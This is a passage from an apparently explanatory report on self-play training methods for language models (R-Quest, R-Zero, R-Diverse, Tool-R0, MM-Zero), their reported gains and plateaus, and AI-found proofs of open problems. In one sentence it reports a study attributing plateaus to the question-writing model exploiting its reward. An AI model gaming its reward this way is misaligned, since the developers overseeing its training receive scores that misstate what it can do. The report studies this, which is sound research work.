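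The paper's own method, R-Quest, trains the Solver to reject invalid questions and has the base model compare each new question with eight others. After ten rounds, the model trained with R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the untrained model on average, whereas the one trained with R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. But R-Quest is not a closed loop, because GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the examples that taught the Solver to recognise invalid questions, and the Solver continued to train on some of them in every round. Training on these examples alone raised the average by less than a point, so their main benefit seems to have been to keep later rounds from making the model worse.

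Other successors also lasted longer than R-Zero:

| Method | Task | Reported course of training |
|---|---|---|
| *R-Diverse* | Mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base still rising after five rounds, at 52.6%; R-Zero fell from 49.1% to 42.9% |
| *Tool-R0* | Using software tools | Smaller models peaked around round three; a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five |
| *MM-Zero* | Questions about images | Still improving after five rounds |

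*R-Diverse* (2026) discourages repeated questions, but its best average was 49.8% when Li and colleagues tested it, so its advantage seems to depend on the training setup. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports no sign of a plateau in its 3-billion-parameter model and suggests that greater capacity delays plateaus. *MM-Zero* (2026) is the strongest exception to the pattern of early plateaus, but R-Quest's ten rounds are a longer test than five.

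Researchers explain the plateaus in several ways. Wang and colleagues cite one study that attributes them to the question writer exploiting its reward, and another that found that stability depends more on which questions enter training than on the reward. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* reports that self-play on programming tasks often stalls because the model has nothing more to learn from the new tasks. Its suggested remedies include larger models, more computation and new material from outside the loop. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also treats stability as the main issue in self-play.

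### Computer-checked proofs of open problems

By late 2026, AI systems had moved beyond competition problems and produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems. These included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, in November 2026.

Models can therefore reach results that were absent from their training text. But the published accounts do not separate the effect of self-training from the effects of human guidance, earlier training on human mathematics, and search. Measuring the effect of self-training would require comparing trained and untrained versions of the same model with the same number of attempts, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did.
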